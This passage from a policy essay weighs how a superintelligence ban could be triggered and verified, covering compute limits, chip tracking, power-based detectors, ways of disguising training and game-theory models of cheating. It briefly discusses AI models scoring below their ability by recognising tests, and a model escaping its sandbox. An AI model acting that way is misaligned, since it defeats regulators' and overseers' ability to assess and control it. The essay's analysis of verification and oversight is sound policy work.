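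A model might also score below its real ability, and a legal threshold would give its developer a reason to allow this. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI company could cheat less deliberately, by rewarding models for scoring just under the threshold without checking how they did it.

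Inspectors could rely less on tests and more on records of real work, as METR partly did at Anthropic. Records are harder for a model to fake, but a company has to let inspectors see them.

### Earlier triggers

A trigger based on training compute is the easiest to apply early, because a company can calculate the total before training begins. It covers large projects whatever their stated purpose, and a model can't affect the result by recognising a test. But it misses progress that comes from better methods. If these cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years. METR's finding that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration suggests this gap is serious. A low limit would also stop harmless projects, such as a very large model for weather forecasting or translation.

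Listing dangerous capabilities, as the Act does with its precursor traits, catches a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train. But it misses any danger nobody thought to list, and inspectors can confirm a capability only after the model has it. It would also restrict security researchers, who need AI that can find weaknesses in computer systems so that somebody can fix them.

Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) targets the process most likely to move faster than the authorities can respond. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and thought the idea might even attract some Republicans. In an interview linked by Reason, he said the process couldn't go unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". His ban would therefore be conditional, unlike the Act's permanent one, though "better control" is even vaguer than the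 Statement's conditions.

Anthropic's figures for August show how much the choice of trigger matters. A ban on fully autonomous AI research would have stopped none of the company's work that month, but it might take effect only once the loop was already running. A ban on research led by AI would have stopped about 26% of the work, and a ban on any collaboration with AI would have stopped more than 90%, including much ordinary programming.

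A limit on the share of research that AI leads could fall between these extremes. A legislature might, for example, let AI lead 30% of a company's research and require permission for more. The limit would still not cover a superintelligence built mainly by people, and companies could reclassify tasks to stay under it. There may also be little time to write such a law. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, a few months into the next Congress.

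Declared intent could trigger a ban even earlier, before a company has trained anything. Several developers say they want to build superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his next company Safe Superintelligence, and Meta calls its main AI group Meta Superintelligence Labs. But a developer could avoid the ban by describing the same project differently, and the ban wouldn't apply to anyone who built superintelligence by accident. It might also apply to a start-up that used the word only to impress investors. American prosecutors can use a defendant's statements as evidence of intent, but a law that punished the statements themselves would probably violate the First Amendment.

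The most workable combination may be to use training compute to decide which companies need inspection, and the degree of research automation to decide what they must stop doing. A company training a large weather model would then have to complete some paperwork but would not be prosecuted.

### Whether an attempt can be identified

Supporters of a simpler ban can reply that it can apply before superintelligence exists. The Statement calls for a prohibition on development, which happens before the system is finished, and the Act would punish attempts. American criminal law generally defines an attempt as intending to commit a crime and taking a substantial step towards it. If someone buys poison to kill a relative, the police can arrest them before anyone drinks it.

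An attempt to build superintelligence is much harder to identify. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same data with the same chips. One wants superintelligence, and the other wants a better research assistant. Only the first is attempting the crime, although the models are equally dangerous. Prosecutors could look for evidence of intent in internal messages or ask employees to testify, but cautious executives would soon stop putting their aims in writing. Both bills also punish recklessness, which would cover the second company if it knew the risk.

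Supporters can also point out that criminal law works mostly by deterrence. Murder laws apply after someone has died, but they still prevent murders. An AI company threatened with dissolution might likewise stay well away from superintelligence. But deterrence requires the company to know roughly how close it is, and METR's findings suggest that even Anthropic is unsure how fast it is moving. The company also has to expect punishment, and the threat of a trial might not worry it much if it thought superintelligence would make it too powerful to prosecute.

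Requiring approval before development starts would avoid the need to prove that a company is trying to build superintelligence. In the debate hosted by Shapira, Max Tegmark compared AI to nuclear power, where a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building a reactor. Nobody has to prove that the company intends a meltdown. Dean Ball objected that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, and would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a restricted setting.

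Ball is right that AI developers can't yet do the equivalent of the reactor calculation. But a regulator could approve development in steps. A company would train a slightly more capable model, let inspectors examine it, and wait for permission before using it for research or training a successor. The wait would delay the company instead of letting its models get further ahead of the inspectors. Each step would have to be too small to produce a superintelligence, and nobody yet knows how small that is.

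## Whether compliance with a ban could be verified

Approving development in small steps works only if inspectors can find every project that needs approval. An international ban also requires each government to believe what the inspectors report about its rivals. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other faces limits too. Opponents of a ban often say that nobody could provide that confidence.

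Objectors are right that inspectors can't check directly for superintelligence. No sensor can detect it from outside a building, and a model can be tested only after it has been trained, when it may recognise the tests. So a treaty has to limit things that people can see and count, such as chips, electricity, training runs and researchers. Nuclear inspectors similarly measure a country's uranium because they can't observe its leaders' intentions.

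Chips are the most promising target for verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings full of chips that use a lot of power. Governments can use export controls to keep advanced chips from people. And the number of operations that chips perform roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be. Algorithms are much harder to control because anyone who has one can copy it.

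### The draft agreement

The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. It is a complete treaty text with commentary, written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

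The proposal's main limits apply to training compute. Developers could train freely below 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10^23.

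These limits are strict. The pause in Sanders and Casar's Act starts at 10^25, ten times higher. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, so it would have exceeded the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended.

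Inspectors would struggle to verify a limit on operations without knowing where the chips are. The draft therefore requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find, register and, if necessary, move these groups of chips.

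Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This looks feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines needed to print them.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or allow training to be spread across many sites. Each measure detects a different kind of cheating.

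| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Small groups of chips |
| Factory and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Chips that smugglers have already moved |
| Meters, cameras and inspectors on site | Forbidden training at a declared site | Anything elsewhere |
| Review of training code | Methods that nobody has approved | Code that the developer hides |
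| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Small, loyal teams |
| Inspections at 24 hours' notice | Chips at a suspected site | Sites that nobody suspects |

### How long 16 chips would take

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. The time a training run takes is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

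At 8-bit precision, a common format for training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each averages half that rate, or 10^15. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 operations in 625,000 seconds, or about a week, and 10^24 in 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

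These figures match those of Scher and colleagues, who call 50% utilisation realistic but optimistic. At 35% utilisation, the same chips would need ten days and nearly three years. At 16-bit precision, an H100 works half as fast, so both times would double.

Larger groups of chips are proportionally faster, and the draft sets a deadline for finding each size.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 | Deadline for finding groups above this size |
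|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |

A hidden group of 5,000 chips could reach 10^24 in just over two days, about a week before the deadline for finding it. To address this, the draft would have governments start looking before the treaty takes effect.

One illegal training run would not necessarily be a disaster, however. A model trained with 10^24 operations and 2025 methods would probably be no better than DeepSeek-V3. The largest training runs had passed 10^26 operations by 2025, and 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform that many. A small hidden project becomes much more dangerous if it can get more capability from each operation.

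### What better algorithms do to the limits

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 16 H100s two years to train would take them eight months after one year of improvements and 80 days after two. After a little over four years, it would take fewer than 10^22 operations, so anyone could train it in a week without telling the inspectors.

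To keep the original protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate:

N = 16 ÷ 3^t

where N is the number of H100s and t is the number of years. N falls to one after about two and a half years. Beyond that, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

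Algorithms could improve faster now that AI does part of the research. At ninefold a year, twice the historical rate on a logarithmic scale, the limit would reach one chip in 15 months. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed 7.2-fold by itself. A similar discovery would cut the two years to about 100 days, possibly with no warning.

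This is why the draft restricts research, even though its drafters call that "normally a bad idea". If the restrictions slowed improvement from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, the limit would take about five years to fall to one chip. If the restrictions failed, the limits on chips would soon fail too.

### Chips that nobody can find

Satellites can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because it needs a large building, uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether one with 1,000 chips could be found, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors looking for clusters that small would depend mostly on sales records and informants.

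Sales records have a serious gap because they miss smuggled chips. According to the draft's commentary, smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. If a secret project got only 1% of the lower figure, it would have 1,000 chips and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Many of the smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, where a cooperative Chinese government could find them, but the search would be unreliable if that government wanted to cheat.

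*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an adversary could also divide a large training run among smaller data centres, none of which would look suspicious on its own. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s would amount to 1,008 chips. The draft forbids linking them for one job, but inspectors who don't know where the groups are would have trouble detecting a violation. Slow connections between sites make such training less efficient, and the draft bans research into improving it.

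Tracking is improving for newer chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who sponsored the bill says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) later reported that the company will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products.

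A chip-tracking tool now exists, but it is for customers who cooperate, and knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing. The Chip Security Act would not necessarily lead to surprise inspections. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill lists "periodic" on-site audits as one option among several. If audits came at predictable times, a smuggler could move the chips before the auditors arrived.

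### Models that already exist

The draft concentrates on stopping new training because training is easier to detect than the misuse of a finished model. Data centres could keep running existing models (inference) under the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer.

That assumption is now out of date. By Anthropic's estimate, its models led 26% of its research a year later. If a treaty let data centres run such models, thousands of copies could look for better training methods while power meters showed only permitted inference. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which could mean reading users' conversations. A treaty might avoid this by allowing only older models, but people would then lose the products they use now.

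Governments could not recall every older model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. The draft's limit of 10^23 operations on further training is meant to stop people from improving these models much, but 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks. This seems to be a weaker part of the draft, because ten weeks of training is far easier to hide than the two years or so that the same chips would need to reach 10^24 operations.

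Developers can also improve a finished model without further training, by giving it better instructions or more time to work on each problem. The draft's list of restricted training methods excludes techniques such as prompting, which don't change the model's parameters. Its inspectors would test for such gains, but detecting them wouldn't take the model away from people who already have it.

### Research that looks like any other

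Limits on research would be hard to verify because inspectors can't count ideas. A mathematician who finds a more efficient way to fit a curve may also have found a way to train AI with less computing power, and might not realise it. The draft allows research on applications such as medical diagnosis but restricts improvements to general-purpose systems, and the same technique can often advance both.

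Researchers are easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A government trying to restart a large programme would have trouble hiding that several hundred well-known researchers had changed jobs.

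Verification would work less well against a small team with a new method and ordinary computers, as the draft's commentary admits. It also depends on research needing people. If AI can do more of the work, a secret project needs fewer experts, so fewer people could reveal it.

### What inspectors would be allowed to see

A developer's code and data are among its most valuable secrets, and the draft treaty would let inspectors from a rival country see them. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the treaty's staff would have to log their access to data, but an expert could still remember code after reading it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

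Compliance is even harder to verify at military data centres. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreign inspectors. Generals would probably insist on this, but it would make a military site the obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

Another weakness of the draft is that every member of an executive council must agree before a suspected site can be inspected. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it. A veto would be very suspicious, but it would not prove that the chips were there.

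Some technical methods could protect secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that copies all traffic entering or leaving a data centre and passes on only its hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it almost always changes if the data changes. Inspectors could later check whether an operator's records match the hashes without having seen the original traffic. But the device monitors only the data centre's connection to the outside world, so it would make smuggling out the results of forbidden work harder without directly preventing the work itself.

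### What researchers have built

Until recently, most of this technology existed only in proposals. In 2026 several researchers tested whether a chip's power use shows what it is doing. Training, unlike inference, repeatedly updates the model's weights, and these updates leave a pattern in the electric current.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) tested whether a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. Using 930 five-second recordings, the method was 97% accurate, including on models that were new to it. Gargiulo then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of them, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested.

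A sensor inside the chip would be cheaper, but inspectors would have to trust the owner's hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used measurements that chips already report about themselves to detect hidden training, with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. Detection fell to 43% against one disguise, which mixed a light form of training with other work.

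Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector to recognize permitted work, rather than cheating, and to raise an alarm at anything else. In tests on one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

But the operator could sabotage this detector while inspectors were setting it up. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine closely during the set-up.

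False alarms could also be a problem at scale. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is good for a single chip, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

A meter on a building's main power supply would be simpler to install. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to track this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs.

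They also simulated eight ways of hiding training. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each cycle so much that the rhythm almost disappeared. Even then, the meter caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computation, which is encouraging because it would slow a cheater down. But nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and because the meter detects the rhythm, not training, other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

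Other methods are further from use. An inspector could ask an operator to repeat part of a training run and compare the results, but this requires honest records of the original run. A company could in principle use cryptography to prove that it had trained a model exactly as it claimed, without revealing the model. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training done by someone else, says such proofs still take a lot of computation and are difficult to use on large models.

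Chips that securely count their own operations would be especially useful, but no working prototype exists. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Ansari reports development times of 18 months to four years for the leading chip companies, followed by another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even the faster estimate adds up to more than five years, and at the historical rate of progress the 16-chip limit would shrink to one chip in half that time.

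### Impossible or merely unbuilt

Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that others can verify and audit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine the technical problems in more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent forms of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They find a plausible way to deal with every practical problem they identify.

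Baker and colleagues also warn that cheaters could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so its optimistic conclusions don't apply to finding 17 hidden chips.

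Compliance can already be verified at most large data centres. Inspectors can find them, and switching off the chips and monitoring them to make sure they stay off is a crude but reliable way to check that nobody is training AI inside. The draft requires this wherever better methods can't provide enough assurance. The technology still missing for those better methods matters mainly because it would let people keep using AI while inspectors checked for forbidden training. More than a billion people now use AI, so switching it off would be extremely unpopular.

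The objectors have a better case about small hidden projects, and better meters alone can't settle it. Suppose informants and spies have a 10% chance each month of exposing a secret project. If the project needs two years, they have a 92% chance of catching it in time. After a year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, the project needs only eight months, and the chance falls to 57%. After another year of such progress, it falls to about 25%.

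Whether 92% is good enough depends on what happens when the inspectors fail. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once". Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, instead concludes from nuclear weapons that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. No arms treaty has offered certainty, and a high risk of exposure may be enough to deter a government that also fears superintelligence, but it may not deter one that expects superintelligence to make it invulnerable.

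The draft's own commentary concedes that as AI becomes more capable, checking that people use chips only for permitted purposes will become harder and more expensive, and "might even become impossible". In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their scheme would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Since then, AI has begun to lead some AI research, one of the changes they were worried about. Their scheme may still work, but it would now need much stricter control over how people use existing models.

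Governments are not close to adopting a system for verifying a ban, although researchers from the United States and China are working on the problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by Chinese and Western authors, examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation. A treaty might also begin with only the parts that both sides can check, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of inspections allowed on Soviet territory each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three.

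The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year under a full nuclear test ban. In August 1963 they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and allowed underground tests to continue. A similar treaty on AI could ban very large training runs and leave research and small groups of chips alone. Governments could use satellites, power meters and inspectors to verify much of it within a few years. But each improvement in training methods would let a cheater use fewer chips, whereas one underground test did not make the next easier to hide.

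## Whether a ban that cannot be verified does harm

Governments might adopt a ban before anyone can properly verify compliance, either because the verification technology is not ready or because generals refuse to let foreign inspectors in. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms treaties to governments' fear of exposing military secrets. A government may prefer paying for an arms race to letting a rival see those secrets.

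A ban that cannot be verified would depend on people keeping their promises. Many critics think it would be worse than no ban, because it would stop only those who do.

### What could get worse

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) predicts that a Western ban would push research into less regulated countries or underground. The article concludes that if superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it". It includes criminals and terrorists among the outlaws, which seems far-fetched for now, because a frontier training run takes thousands of chips and specialised staff. A government, however, could pay for such a run and hide some of it.

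Anthropic makes a more careful version of the argument. According to Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*, the company thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good, but not one that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Supporters of a ban largely agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

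If the leader obeys a ban, a follower that cheats has less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that honest parties would slow a cheater somewhat just by stopping.

A secret project would probably be more dangerous than a public one. METR could study how fast Anthropic was progressing because the company let METR's staff in, but nobody outside would evaluate a secret laboratory. A government would probably put such a laboratory under the military or an intelligence agency. If a model there escaped its sandbox, other developers might never hear about it and could repeat the mistake.

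Safety research might also stop. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks that a pause should allow researchers to keep working on the safety of real AI systems. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was not speaking for the company.) But an experiment on controlling a model can look much like one on improving it. Without inspectors, an honest government could not prove which kind its laboratories were running, so it might stop both to avoid suspicion. That would waste much of the extra time a ban is supposed to provide. Gan assumes in his model that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

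The last worry is that a treaty could create false confidence, leading governments to spend less on spying, on defences against AI attacks, and on the checks the treaty lacks. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, since a government that distrusts a treaty might just as well spy more.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government gains G by cheating undetected and loses S if others catch it in time, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays when

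(1 − p) × G > p × S

To deter the government, the chance of detection must therefore be greater than G/(G + S). If G is 10 and S is 5, the threshold is 10/15, or two-thirds. Cheating then brings an average gain of 2.5 if the chance of detection is 50%, and an average loss of 2 if it is 80%.

| Gain from cheating (G) | Penalty if caught (S) | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17% |
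| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |

A government that expects superintelligence to make it invulnerable is in the bottom row. Larger penalties would help. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a deal, and throttling trade could also punish a country that broke one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (If Anyone Builds It) goes further and accepts that signatories might have to use military force.

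Severe penalties are hard to use without good evidence. Allies may not join sanctions over a suspicion, and a complying country has no way to clear itself. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of chemical and biological weapons that Iraq no longer had. A lack of verification therefore makes the threat of severe penalties less credible, as well as making violations less likely to be detected.

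Gan's model gives a more hopeful figure, even when the only penalty for cheating is that the other country resumes development. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 in an open race. A country therefore gains 0.7 (G) by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 (S) if caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Spies and whistleblowers might manage that without inspectors. But the ban would be a poor defence against a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than the model assumes. Such a government would still succeed 68% of the time.

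### If superintelligence would destroy its builder

So far, G has assumed that the cheater can control what it builds. Suppose instead that success is worth 10 to the builder, losing control costs it 100, and r is the chance of losing control. The gain from undetected cheating becomes

G = (1 − r) × 10 − r × 100

If r is 2%, G is 7.8, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67% to 61%. If r is 5%, it falls to 47%. Above about 9%, G is negative, so the government has no reason to cheat even if it is certain it won't be caught. If both governments believe that superintelligence would certainly destroy whoever built it, they need a ban only to reassure each other.

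Whether an unverified ban does harm depends on how risky each government believes development to be. If one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 1%, the ban stops the first but does little to deter the second, which still gains 8.9 by cheating. Development would then continue under the government more confident that it could stay in control, and that confidence might come from carelessness. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, called "Subversion", in which the leading country pauses out of fear and the one behind sees a chance to overtake it.

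Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that fear of losing control is growing and making mutual restraint more likely. Some recent evidence supports this. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, and that Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". But the journal did not call for slowing down, and guardrails are much weaker than a ban.

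The same beliefs determine whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race whatever the other did, or a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Either can catch a hare alone, and will leave to hunt one if he expects the other to leave.

Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a game, suppose you value a world led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at zero. If both rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The average value to your country is then:

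| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 33 |

This is a stag hunt, because your country should do whatever it expects the rival to do. If your government thought its own project carried only a 30% chance of extinction, rushing alone would be worth 70, which is more than the 63 from mutual restraint, so your country would face a prisoner's dilemma instead.

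An unverified ban can work in a stag hunt if it creates enough trust. With the values in the table, a country should comply if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to comply. Katzke and Futerman use different payoffs: each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, the threshold is only 11%. They conclude that verification need not be close to perfect, and that its main purpose may be to establish some initial trust.

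Both sets of numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on how bad a race would be. A mere promise could matter in the first example, where both sides would act differently if signing a treaty raised each one's confidence in the other from 50% to 60%, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, since a country that is sure its rivals will cheat has a reason to cheat first.

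Fear of catastrophe can also weaken a ban. Gan points out that if a race looks dangerous enough, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting rather than race, so its threat to resume development is not credible. In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. A rival that doesn't share the fear could exploit this by cheating, so the ban would need some other penalty.

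### The Biological Weapons Convention

*If Anyone Builds It* cites biological weapons treaties among its precedents for verifying compliance. They are a poor precedent, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But the convention is probably the best historical test of an unverified ban.

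The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and was already breaking it when it came into force in 1975. By then the government had set up Biopreparat to develop biological weapons under the cover of civilian medical research. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

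Western governments suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk but couldn't prove it. They badly underestimated the programme until 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. If an insider had a one-in-15 chance of exposing such a project each year, a two-year AI project would have a 13% chance of exposure. One case can't establish a rate, but 13% is far below the two-thirds in the first example.

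The Soviet programme fits several of the critics' predictions. The work was secret and military, the civilian institutes made it hard to recognise, and the officials responsible covered up the safety failure at Sverdlovsk for years. Many of the scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too, as one would expect in a stag hunt without trust.

It is less clear that the convention made any of this worse. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and might well have expanded its programme anyway. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty existed, so trust in the treaty was not why the United States disarmed. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. In the model's terms, G was close to zero for the United States and much larger for the Soviet Union, so the same weak ban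 suited one but did not deter the other.

Defenders of the convention argue that it nevertheless created a strong norm. Nearly 190 countries now belong, and none admits to having biological weapons. The convention also gave governments grounds to complain once they had evidence. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted to it and ordered it shut down. The two countries also pressed South Africa in 1994 about a smaller programme it had run while a member.

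The norm probably helped end these programmes, though both countries were also changing their governments at the time. It may have done more to discourage other countries from ever starting a programme, but nobody can count those countries. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

A norm against biological weapons can be useful even if it works slowly, because a country that has them is not safe from retaliation. But superintelligence might give its builder a permanent advantage or escape the builder's control, and in either case exposing the project 15 years later would achieve nothing.

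### Why nobody has cloned a person

Restraint without inspectors has been more successful with human reproductive cloning. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal ban. As far as anyone knows, no cloned child has ever been born, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 with a technique similar to the one used for Dolly.

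The case of human cloning shows that scientists can leave something undone for decades when almost everyone finds it repugnant. But they had little reason to do it, since a cloned child would bring no military power and little money, and attempts would probably cause many miscarriages and birth defects. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. No government feels less secure because a rival might clone a baby, so there was never much of a race to stop.

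A ban on superintelligence might have to prevent every violation, because a single one could be a disaster for everyone. The norm against creating gene-edited babies survived a violation because it only needed to make violations rare. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, which most scientists considered unacceptable. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed.

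### Better or worse than no ban

On Carlsmith's figures, an open race that each side is equally likely to win has a 55% chance of causing extinction. If your country keeps an unverified ban, the chance is 10% if the rival also keeps it and 60% if the rival cheats. The ban therefore reduces the chance of extinction if the rival is more than 10% likely to comply. If secrecy made the rival's project much more dangerous, raising the 60% to 80%, the rival would have to be more than 36% likely to comply.

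These thresholds are much lower than the 57% at which your country would comply, because they leave out who ends up in charge. This explains some of the disagreement about unverified bans. Someone who cares only about extinction could reasonably support a ban that will probably fail, while a defence minister who also fears domination by a rival could reasonably refuse to sign it.

An unverified ban is also safer if it is short, because better algorithms help a hidden project catch up. Carlsmith calculates that at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a cheater with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The ban should explicitly protect safety research, even though this would give cheaters some cover, because otherwise the honest countries would gain little from stopping.

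The best argument for a ban that cannot be verified is that it could be a first step towards a verified one. Scher and colleagues don't think promises are enough, but they still propose to build up to their full agreement in stages. An unverified ban could give officials a reason to exchange lists of data centres and try out inspections before much depended on them.

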